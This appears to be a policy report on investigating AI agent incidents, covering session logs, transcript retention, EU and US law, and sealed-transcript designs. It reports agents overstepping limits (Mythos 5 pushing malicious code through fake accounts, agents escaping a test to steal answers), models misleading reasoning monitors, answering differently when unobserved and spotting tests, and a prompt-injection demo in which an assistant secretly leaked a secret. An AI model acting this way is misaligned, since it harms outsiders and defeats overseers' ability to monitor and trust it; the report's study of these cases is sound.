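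| One agent left instructions that later agents found and used | Public messages and the later agents' transcripts | `SEND_EXTERNAL` in one session and `READ_EXTERNAL` in others, with nothing to connect them |
| Some agents had faulty task instructions | The instructions themselves | Nothing |
| Mythos 5 dismissed signs that its target was real | Tool results and the model's reasoning | Nothing |

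Some of this evidence also existed outside AISI. The malicious code change was on a public website, where a human reviewer refused to approve it, so investigators could have learned something about that incident even if AISI had deleted its transcripts. In Marta's case, the venue would have a copy of the form and the attached absence list, but no record of why the assistant attached the list.

Investigators may need to compare several sessions to explain an agent's behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried a prohibited route in seven of 10 runs with such errors. AISI also found unsanctioned behaviour in runs with adequate instructions, so the errors couldn't be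 the whole explanation. An investigator who looked only at the runs with errors might have blamed the instructions for everything.

AISI had written the instructions, so it could check them without a transcript. A provider investigating a customer's session often needs the transcript, because the instructions may exist only in the customer's messages.

Labels also don't record why an agent did not do something. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how often eight models would attack an outsider in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did, so they would look equally safe in a count of attacks.

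Opus 5.5's stated reasons for holding back were mainly that the attack was harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's were mainly practical obstacles. The difference matters for predicting future behaviour because a model that stops only when an attack is difficult may continue when it becomes easier.

Even with the full text, the researchers were unsure how much safer the newer Claude models were. The models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often suspected that they were in a safety test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

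### When the text misleads investigators

Järviniemi and colleagues consider the models' reasoning crucial to understanding the AISI incident. They also caution that this reasoning comes from the models under investigation, and say they have no clear way to verify it.

Anthropic found an example of this danger when it tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. They caught the other cases, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in every case.

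A bare list of actions wouldn't contain the argument that misled the monitor. But an abstracted record can still contain the monitor's mistake if it also includes the agent's apparent intentions, as Staft's tags do. A program that took the reasoning at face value might record that Mythos 5 was attacking a simulated target.

Summaries have the same weakness. In the AISI incident, the agent's summary used words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people and systems as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral descriptions before running their experiments. If AISI had kept only the original summary, its main record of the incident would have been the false account it was trying to investigate.

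Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem either, because its answers can depend on who it is told will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to Anthropic's follow-up questions, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see.

The amount of reasoning available also varied. In the 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning for 500 of Mythos 5's runs, and the full reasoning for another 100. They used the first group to count attacks and the second to study the model's reasoning, which outside investigators may see only in summary.

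### Why tests are easier to investigate

AISI and Anthropic could search whole sets of transcripts because these came from tests and training and didn't contain customers' private conversations. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts included security exercises, other evaluations and training runs. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it. A provider would find it much harder to justify searching or publishing transcripts from people like Marta. Of these investigations, only the 2025 postmortem concerned ordinary users' conversations, and Anthropic restricted its engineers' access to them.

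The test transcripts still raised privacy concerns, because the agents had contacted real people. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group received versions with sensitive information removed. All the results in AISI's follow-up came from the unredacted transcripts, so they don't show whether investigators could have reached the same conclusions from the redacted versions.

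AISI also agreed to give METR the transcripts for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The wider access matters because an investigator who receives only the sessions a company has flagged can't discover what the company's search missed. Preparing material for METR had already led Anthropic to the fourth incident.

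Investigators can also repeat a test more easily than a customer's session. AISI controlled the simulated network, so it could rebuild much of the situation. In Marta's case, the venue might have changed its web page since the session, and Marta might have edited the absence list.

Short retention periods would be another obstacle. Anthropic found the January incident in August, about seven months later. Under a 30-day retention limit like the one it set for some business customers, the transcript would have been deleted by March.

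## What does the law say about keeping or deleting session records?

Under European privacy law, a label sequence can be personal data for the provider that made it but anonymous for an outsider who receives it. Laws on AI incidents focus on what a provider must report and mostly don't specify how much of the session it must keep.

### The test for personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Anyone responsible for such information needs a legal basis for keeping it, may keep it only as long as its purpose requires, and must respond to requests for access or deletion. Anonymous information is exempt.

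Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect is linked to them. The label `USER_APPROVAL` describes something a user did, so it relates to that user. Even a run of tool calls would relate to Marta if the provider used it to decide whether to suspend her account. None of her labels concern the two colleagues on medical leave, so replacing the transcript with labels would probably remove the colleagues from the record.

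It is harder to decide whether Marta is identifiable. The legal test, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), takes account of "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", whether by the organisation responsible for the data or by another person. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on the cost, the time required and the available technology.

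In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, published an opinion with three criteria for anonymous data:

- Nobody can single out a person's record.
- Nobody can link two records about the same person.
- Nobody can infer information about a person.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need a closer risk assessment. A long label sequence will often fail the first, since a typical 20-step sequence may be unique among 10 million users. A stable pseudonym fails the second, and a group of identical sequences that all carry the same alert fails the third.

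The opinion isn't binding and is older than the GDPR. It also concluded that k-anonymity prevents singling out, which Cohen and Nissim later disproved. In its strictest passage, the opinion treats a masked copy of event-level data as personal data if the organisation sharing it keeps the identifiable originals. Under that reading, a provider that kept its transcripts could never share individual label sequences as anonymous data, however little the recipient knew.

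### EDPS v SRB

The EU's Court of Justice took a more flexible view in September 2025. The case arose from the collapse of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on possible compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with each name replaced by a code. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution* describes the code as a random 33-character reference. Only the SRB could link it to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

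The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) reports two conclusions relevant to session records. Pseudonymised data, which can be tied to a person only with separately held information, are not personal data in every case and for every holder. The right perspective for judging whether a person is identifiable also depends on the circumstances. The case fell under the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

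For the SRB, which held the key, the comments remained personal data. According to the full judgment, reproduced by Lexploria, they might not be personal data for Deloitte if two conditions are met. Deloitte must be unable to undo the protection, and it must be unable to get around it by other methods, such as cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court didn't decide whether these conditions were met. It sent the case back to the lower court, as EUR-Lex's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025) records.

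The table shows how this reasoning would apply to a label sequence with exact times. Its answers are likely readings of the law, since no court has ruled on such a record.

| Who holds it | What they could match it to | Personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, with session identifiers and an account table | The account table | Yes |
| The provider, after deleting the table and the transcript | Billing and usage records with the same times | Probably |
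| A research group that has no other session data | Public code or published chat histories, for a few users | Probably not for most users |
| Marta's employer, with logs from staff computers | The logs | Yes |

Deleting the account table may not stop a session record from being personal data if the provider can find the same session in its billing records. Deleting the billing records too may not be enough, because the Court held in earlier cases that data can be personal if the holder has a legal way to get the missing information from someone else.

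The research group's position is less secure than it looks, because it depends on what other data the group can obtain. The Court treats a re-identification method as unlikely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. A contract that bans re-identification helps, but it isn't the same as a legal prohibition. Re-identification attempts have also become cheaper, as the attack on Anthropic's published interviews showed.

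Passing the file on can also make it personal data. If the research group gave the sequences to Marta's employer, they would be personal data for the employer and, indirectly, for the group. Any employer with logs could download the file from a public website, so a provider would struggle to argue that nobody who downloads it has the means to identify a user. In a 2024 case about a press release that didn't name the person it described, the Court considered whether readers could identify that person using the internet.

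When an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who may receive it. The SRB lost on this point because only the organisation's own ability to identify people at the time of collection counts. A provider that plans to share label sequences with researchers should therefore say so in its privacy notice, even if the researchers could never tell whose sessions they are.

### The digital omnibus

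The European Commission wanted to write a version of this ruling into the GDPR. Its digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws proposed in November 2025, would have changed the definition of personal data so that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person. The information wouldn't have become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This would have favoured the research group more than the Court's approach to passing data on.

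EU governments resisted the new definition of personal data. A February 2026 draft removed it, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), and a compromise text of 21 May still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a text of 3 September that brought back part of the idea outside the general definition, which stayed the same. Under that text, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual.

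The governments settled their negotiating position in October, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it on the 21st. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. An explanatory paper by the Council describes one such amendment, a new Article 29a, which would move part of the "means reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding articles. It would also have the European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, issue an opinion on how to judge whether pseudonymisation works.

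The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until the two institutions agree, the GDPR's definition and the Court's ruling apply unchanged.

### What incident laws require

A second omnibus, on AI, moved faster. The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the provisional agreement that negotiators reached on 7 May, they would apply from 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The table uses the new dates.

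| Rule | Who must comply | Starting date | Would labels be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, automatic logs | Providers and business users of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Often |
| AI Act, serious incidents in high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | In practice, the same dates | For a first notice, but rarely for finding the cause |
| AI Act, serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of those models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No, if the developer follows the EU's code of practice |
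| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2026 | For the report, but not always for deciding whether to file one |

High-risk systems include those that sort job applications. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) works through this example. An ordinary office assistant like Marta's probably isn't high-risk. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is responsible for meeting the requirements, although it may depend on the model's developer for technical information.

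Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk, and help monitor how it works in use. Providers and business users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly privacy law, provides otherwise.

A timestamped sequence of labels is a record of events, so it could meet this duty if the labels are detailed enough to reveal the relevant risks. The Act doesn't generally require a system to log prompts or outputs. Only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, must the log include the input data that led to a match. Still, if a hiring tool recorded only `READ_PRIVATE` and `REPORT_DONE`, a regulator couldn't tell from the log whether the tool rejected applicants unfairly, and could reasonably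 find the log inadequate.

### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for the rest.

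The provider may send an incomplete report first, and labels could be enough for that. It must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the system and doesn't mention transcripts. But a provider that had kept only labels often couldn't explain the cause, as Marta's three possible stories illustrate.

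Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents. Many follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the code calls for the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The code itself also calls for the analysis to describe the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that contributed to them, neither of which labels can supply. Developers are expected to keep the documentation for at least five years, but this covers what they gathered about the incident, not every session they ran.

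The definition of a serious incident was written for finished systems and does not fit models well. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that Commission guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, which might otherwise not count because they cause no physical damage.

Marta's incident would probably trigger none of these duties, but if her firm is in the EU, the GDPR requires it to document the facts of the data breach, its effects and what the firm did about it. The firm must also notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people affected at risk. `SEND_EXTERNAL` doesn't show that the file contained details of two people's medical leave, so the firm would need the transcript or the venue's copy of the form.

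### California's high threshold

California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The 15-day report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could write the whole report from a free-text summary, but only part of it from labels.

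The difficulty is deciding whether an incident qualifies in the first place. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines a case from July 2026 in which agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from a test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The incident could therefore qualify only under the fourth, which covers models that use deceptive techniques against their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

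Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met every part of this definition. It was unclear, for example, whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to finish the task. A label sequence would look the same either way. The developer would need the agents' reasoning and messages to know whether it had to report the break-in, but the law doesn't require the developer to keep them for that purpose.

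California officials said the incident fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI recommends that lawmakers include near misses and specify what data developers must preserve.

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition, so it has the same gap. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours (METR, *Frontier AI regulations*). The federal government may add its own rules. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and appointed an official to design the process. Federal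 agencies have also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

### When a court wants the logs

Courts can order companies to keep much more than incident laws require. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete, and applied even where privacy laws might have required deletion. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June.

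OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in late September, after the parties reached an agreement, but it still had to keep the logs it had already preserved. The order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant ones. The court accepted that users had a real privacy interest but found it sufficiently protected because the sample was limited to 20 million of tens of billions of logs, identifying details were removed, and an order restricted who could use the material. The district judge upheld this decision in January 2026.

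These conversations still contained their text, which the plaintiffs needed to find out whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. A label such as `REPORT_DONE` would have been useless to them. Because the text remained, de-identification alone gave limited protection, as with the published interviews. Much of the protection came from the restrictions on the lawyers.

Under US federal rules, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. A provider can't avoid this duty by reducing a transcript to labels once it expects a lawsuit. If it loses the records, a court can order measures to make up for the harm. If it destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the provider. Routine deletion before anyone expects a dispute is much safer legally, so a provider worried about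 lawsuits has a reason to delete sessions before it knows which ones went wrong.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A voluntary scheme may go further than the incident laws. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Keeping only labels would not be enough under the draft because, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials from incidents.

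Members would report an agent that enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would also report some near misses. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. If Marta's provider were a member, it would probably have to report the disclosure of the absence list, although the disclosure falls below the thresholds of both the AI Act and SB 53.

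The initial report would be confidential and due within four business days. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. The member could keep the full evidence while SAFE looked for failures that recur across companies. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the scheme to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. An Nvidia executive compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. Unlike a flight recorder, which records events automatically, the NASA system relies on written accounts that people choose to submit and that have their names removed.

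The aviation system also gives reporters some protection from penalties, which SAFE so far does not. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a TinyFish company newsletter, argues that anything a member preserves for the scheme could become evidence in a lawsuit against that member, because the draft leaves the rights of regulators and affected parties intact. The OpenAI case makes this concern realistic. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been very little pushback. However, companies have not yet had to hand over anything damaging.

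The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists SAFE as a current request for comments, so it does not bind anyone yet. The Linux Foundation says the scheme would respect members' existing legal and contractual obligations. A provider that had promised a customer not to keep prompts would presumably have to honour that promise, so it would have no prompts to preserve after an incident.

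## Can transcripts be kept but locked away?

A provider can keep the full text of a session but restrict who may open it, when and why. Investigators can then read this sealed transcript after an incident, while staff have no routine access to it. Designs differ mainly in who holds the text and who can unlock it.

We can test each design on Marta's session. Suppose an automated monitor flags it as "Data disclosure, high", but nobody knows whether the venue's page, Marta or the model prompted the disclosure. An investigator needs to see what the assistant read, and should also check whether other users' assistants read the same page.

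### Keeping the text for 30 days

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each variation may look harmless, so a monitor has to compare many of them. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put business at risk, according to a company report quoted by Axios.

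By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled path, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can see a log of this kind. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that the log is signed, so customers can verify it independently of the systems that serve the models. Each entry gives the reason for access, either a safety review or the investigation of an incident affecting the customer. The log covers only reading by people, so a safety classifier can process a whole session without creating an entry.

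This arrangement works well if the monitor flags Marta's session. A reviewer can then find the hidden line, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged text for up to two years. But Marta's session looks ordinary, so the monitor may miss it. If it does, the text will already have been deleted when the venue mentions the absence list five weeks later.

The right time limit depends on how long incidents take to come to light. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, a 30-day limit loses a share e^(−30/m) of the transcripts before anyone asks for them. That share is 5% for a mean delay of 10 days, 37% for 30 days and 61% for 60 days.

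The June rule didn't change Anthropic's consumer plans, which already kept conversations. Under its 2025 consumer policy, Anthropic could keep flagged text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, so the scores could outlast the text needed to check them. Anthropic also keeps safety classifier results for business customers with zero data retention.

The 30-day rule also leaves the text in several places. When customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon stores their text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* specifies that Amazon does any human review and doesn't share the text with the model's developer, so an Anthropic investigator couldn't search those sessions for the venue's page.

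### Leaving the text with the customer

Many business customers, particularly in regulated industries, had difficulty accepting 30-day retention. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded with systems that let the customer hold the text while the provider's software monitors it. The table draws on OpenAI's preview and on Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
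|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Where the text can be | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's key | The customer's own cloud account, under its own key |
| Who receives an alert | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity | The customer |
| Who reads the text after an alert | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer, with no review by Anthropic staff required |

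Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers. Many of them agreed that a person should check alerts to confirm misuse and clear false alarms, but wanted that person to be one of their own staff. Strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, and the customers already have people with the right training and clearance.

In Marta's case, her firm could open the transcript and find the hidden line. But in a small firm the alert might go to the office manager, who is Marta. OpenAI would know only that a serious disclosure had happened. It couldn't tell whether to fix the model without the transcript, and the firm might see no reason to send it.

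The monitors may also miss this kind of incident. Anthropic's monitor looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI also mentions agents that keep acting after someone tells them to stop. An assistant that attaches the wrong file to an enquiry doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia describes Private Safety Processing as a way to detect abuse while protecting privacy, not as a forensic record for businesses. He points out that OpenAI never claimed it was such a record, and that the burden of investigating moves to the customer.

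OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, date the white paper to 22 September and identify an unsolved problem. The system limits what OpenAI can learn from each review, but the information can add up over many reviews. For example, eight categories and four levels of severity would make 32 possible alerts, enough to give each letter of the alphabet its own. An attacker who took control of the reviewing software could then spell out a 12-letter password in 12 alerts.

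Anthropic's technical documentation now lists Enterprise Frontier Safeguards among the arrangements it offers, but companies must apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* doesn't guarantee access. The rollout on Bedrock is less advanced. Amazon still describes customer-held storage and keys as planned, and eligible customers there have zero data retention until 31 December 2026. Until then, their incidents will be harder to investigate than they would be under either the 30-day rule or the finished system.

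### A dishonest customer, or several customers

A customer that holds both the text and the key can hide its own wrongdoing. If a company used Claude to plan a cyberattack, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would send the alert to that company. OpenAI could do more, because it can use the alert's category and severity to decide whether to take action against an account, but it couldn't check whether the alert was right. A security firm testing a client's network with permission might trigger the same alert as an attacker. The firm could appeal by sharing the session, but if its contract with the client forbade that, it would look like a guilty customer refusing to share.

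One exception comes from US law, which requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even when the customer has zero data retention.

Customers who control their own encryption keys can also make evidence unreadable to the provider that stores it. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, if a customer disables the key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour, and if someone deletes the key, Anthropic can't recover the data. In rare cases Anthropic preserves severely harmful content for an investigation. The customer can see this in its log, which protects honest customers but also alerts guilty ones that their content has been preserved.

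Letting customers hold the transcripts works much better when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a company's stolen login, the company has the records and a strong reason to investigate.

Splitting the key among three holders, such as the customer, the provider and an independent body, would make it harder for one of them to block an investigation. Adi Shamir published a suitable method in 1979. The software hides the key K in a straight line,

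f(x) = K + ax (mod p),

where a is a random number and p is a large prime. Each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two points reveal the line and therefore K, while one point on its own leaves every possible key equally likely. The provider and the independent body could then open a transcript without the customer, as long as the customer couldn't delete the encrypted file. Neither company's announcement includes such a split, and a bank that wants sole control of its data might refuse it.

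Misuse spread over several customers is harder to deal with. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or security tools in another. Together, the questions may point to an attack. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are ten times as likely as other users to ask each of three such questions. One question raises the odds to about one in 1,000, and all three raise them to about one in ten, if the questions are independent. If an attacker asked each question through a different customer's account, each customer's records would contain only one of them, and a monitor that raised an alert at one in 20 would miss all three.

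Neither announcement explains how the monitoring would combine text held by separate customers. The provider could compare alerts, but signs too weak to trigger an alert would be missing from the comparison. As Gogia points out, a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The provider could store a score for each session, but that score would be an abstracted record, and the provider would need a way to link sessions that belong to the same attacker.

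Accidents raise the same difficulty. To find other assistants that had read the venue's page, OpenAI would need every customer to search its own records.

### Tying labels to a sealed transcript

A provider could use labels for everyday monitoring and open the transcript only when an investigation needs it. The investigator then needs proof that the transcript is the original. As in Staft, the tagging system described earlier, a hash can supply it, because the code changes if anyone alters the file. The provider stores

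c = H(T)

with the labels, where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and T is the transcript.

The provider could still rewrite both the transcript and its hash. To prevent this, at the time of the session it can give the hash to someone else, such as the customer or a public log operator. Even then, the hash doesn't prove that the transcript was complete when the provider sealed it.

Hashing each step separately would let an investigator open the venue's page and leave the absence list sealed. But short texts are easy to guess from their hashes. If Marta had approved an action by typing "yes", anyone with the hash could hash "yes", "ok" and "go ahead" until one matched. A six-digit staff number has only a million possible values, which an ordinary computer can test in seconds.

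The provider can prevent such guessing by adding a salt, a random string, to each step before hashing it. For step i,

c_i = H(r_i ‖ T_i),

where r_i is the salt, T_i is the text of the step, and ‖ means joining the two. An attacker who tried "yes" would also have to guess the salt. With a 128-bit salt, trying every possibility at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10^19 years. The salt must stay sealed with the text. Websites often store salts beside hashed passwords, but here that would let the attacker try "yes" with the right salt straight away.

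The provider can then combine the five codes into one for the whole session:

C = H(c_1 ‖ c_2 ‖ c_3 ‖ c_4 ‖ c_5).

To open only the second step, it gives the investigator the text of the venue's page, the salt r_2 and all five codes. The investigator recalculates c_2 and C. If both match, the page was part of the sealed session. The absence list remains hidden.

Long texts need salts too if someone else has a copy. Marta's employer could hash the log on her computer and search a shared file of incident records for the same hash. If the formats matched exactly, this would identify her session with near certainty, however common her labels were.

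However, salts also keep investigators from seeing which sessions involved the same page. Without salts, every session in which an assistant read the venue's page would have the same code at that step, so the provider could count those sessions without opening any. A keyed hash is a compromise in which the provider mixes the same secret key into the hash of every outside page, so that it can find matches but outsiders can't test their guesses. Even so, a page that showed the current date would get a new code every day.

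If the provider encrypts the transcript and later destroys the only key, the labels, times and hash remain. Nobody can turn the hash back into the text, but someone who still has both an exact copy and the salts, which are both necessary, can prove that the copy matches. With both, Marta could show years later that the instruction came from the page. The label sequence remains as identifying as before, and destroying the key once a lawsuit is likely could bring the same penalties as deleting the transcript.

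### Letting a model read the transcript in secure hardware

CORDE, the system that Shiina and colleagues presented in November 2026, lets an AI model investigate a transcript and give the provider only a report. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. It works as follows:

1. The assistant runs inside the protected environment. Before sending any data, the user's device checks a signed fingerprint of the software to confirm that it is the expected version.
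2. The system encrypts saved conversations and releases the key only to software with the right fingerprint.
3. Before any of the user's data leaves for a website, another service or the provider, the system records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a separate protected log. If the log doesn't confirm the entry, the data stays inside.
4. The user can retrieve the entries, which carry signatures and consecutive numbers. If one is missing or altered, the user sees an error.

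Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this on a synthetic case much like Marta's. A user gave an assistant a confidential reference and asked it not to send the reference to outside services. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's page contained instructions to put the reference into a web address and not mention doing so. The assistant complied and gave the user only the opening hours.

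The log contained the full address, including the reference. The simulated user reported the problem with the reference blanked out, and the provider asked an investigating model to find the cause. The model read the saved conversation inside the protected environment and traced the instruction to the web page's response. Its report left out the reference, so the provider got an explanation without seeing the secret.

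The demonstration shows the design can work, but not how often an investigation would succeed. The conversation was short and the malicious instruction was easy to find. The provider's request didn't mention prompt injection, but asked whether each instruction came from the user, the assistant or a tool. AI models did much worse on the real failures described earlier, finding the decisive step in fewer than a quarter of them.

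The secret also stayed out of the report only because the model followed an instruction to omit it. Hidden commands in a transcript could mislead the investigating model just as they misled the first assistant. CORDE records disclosures but doesn't decide whether they are acceptable, so the user would learn what had leaked only by checking the log.

Checking the log could take a lot of work. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent called outside tools an average of 18.5 times per task, and each call created a log entry. Marta would have to find one suspicious form among her assistant's ordinary searches and messages.

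Recording the disclosures took little time. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 seconds without it, an increase of 0.44%. But the comparison system also ran in secure hardware, so the increase excludes the overhead of the hardware protection. The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. If a task took 15 seconds and needed the same number of log entries, the 0.8 seconds spent recording them would add about 5%. All 13,402 tool requests matched their log entries.

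CORDE replaces trust in the provider's staff with trust in the chip makers, whoever reviewed the code, and parts of the software that the automatic checks don't cover, including the program that runs the model. Shiina and colleagues also assume that the provider won't cheat in ways users could notice, such as logging a message that only the provider can decrypt, which would leave a record but keep the contents from the user. Their guarantees don't cover leaks through timing or what recipients do with the data later. If too many of the log's machines fail at once, the keys to saved conversations can be lost.

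Software updates are another difficulty, because each new version has a new fingerprint and the provider needs a safe way to give it access to old conversations. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges for such systems.

CORDE doesn't solve the two hard cases for customer custody. It keeps each user's data separate and rejects attempts to combine data across users, so the investigating model couldn't look for the venue's page in other people's sessions. Users can also see every report that goes to the provider, so a guilty user would learn about the investigation.

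### How aviation removes names

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Linux Foundation compared with SAFE, keeps people's names as long as its analysts need them. A pilot who reports a problem gives contact details on a separate strip. Analysts read the report and may phone the pilot to clear up anything they don't understand. They then return the strip, remove names from the report, and generalise or delete dates and other details that could identify someone. The report enters the public database only after that. The system's promise of confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

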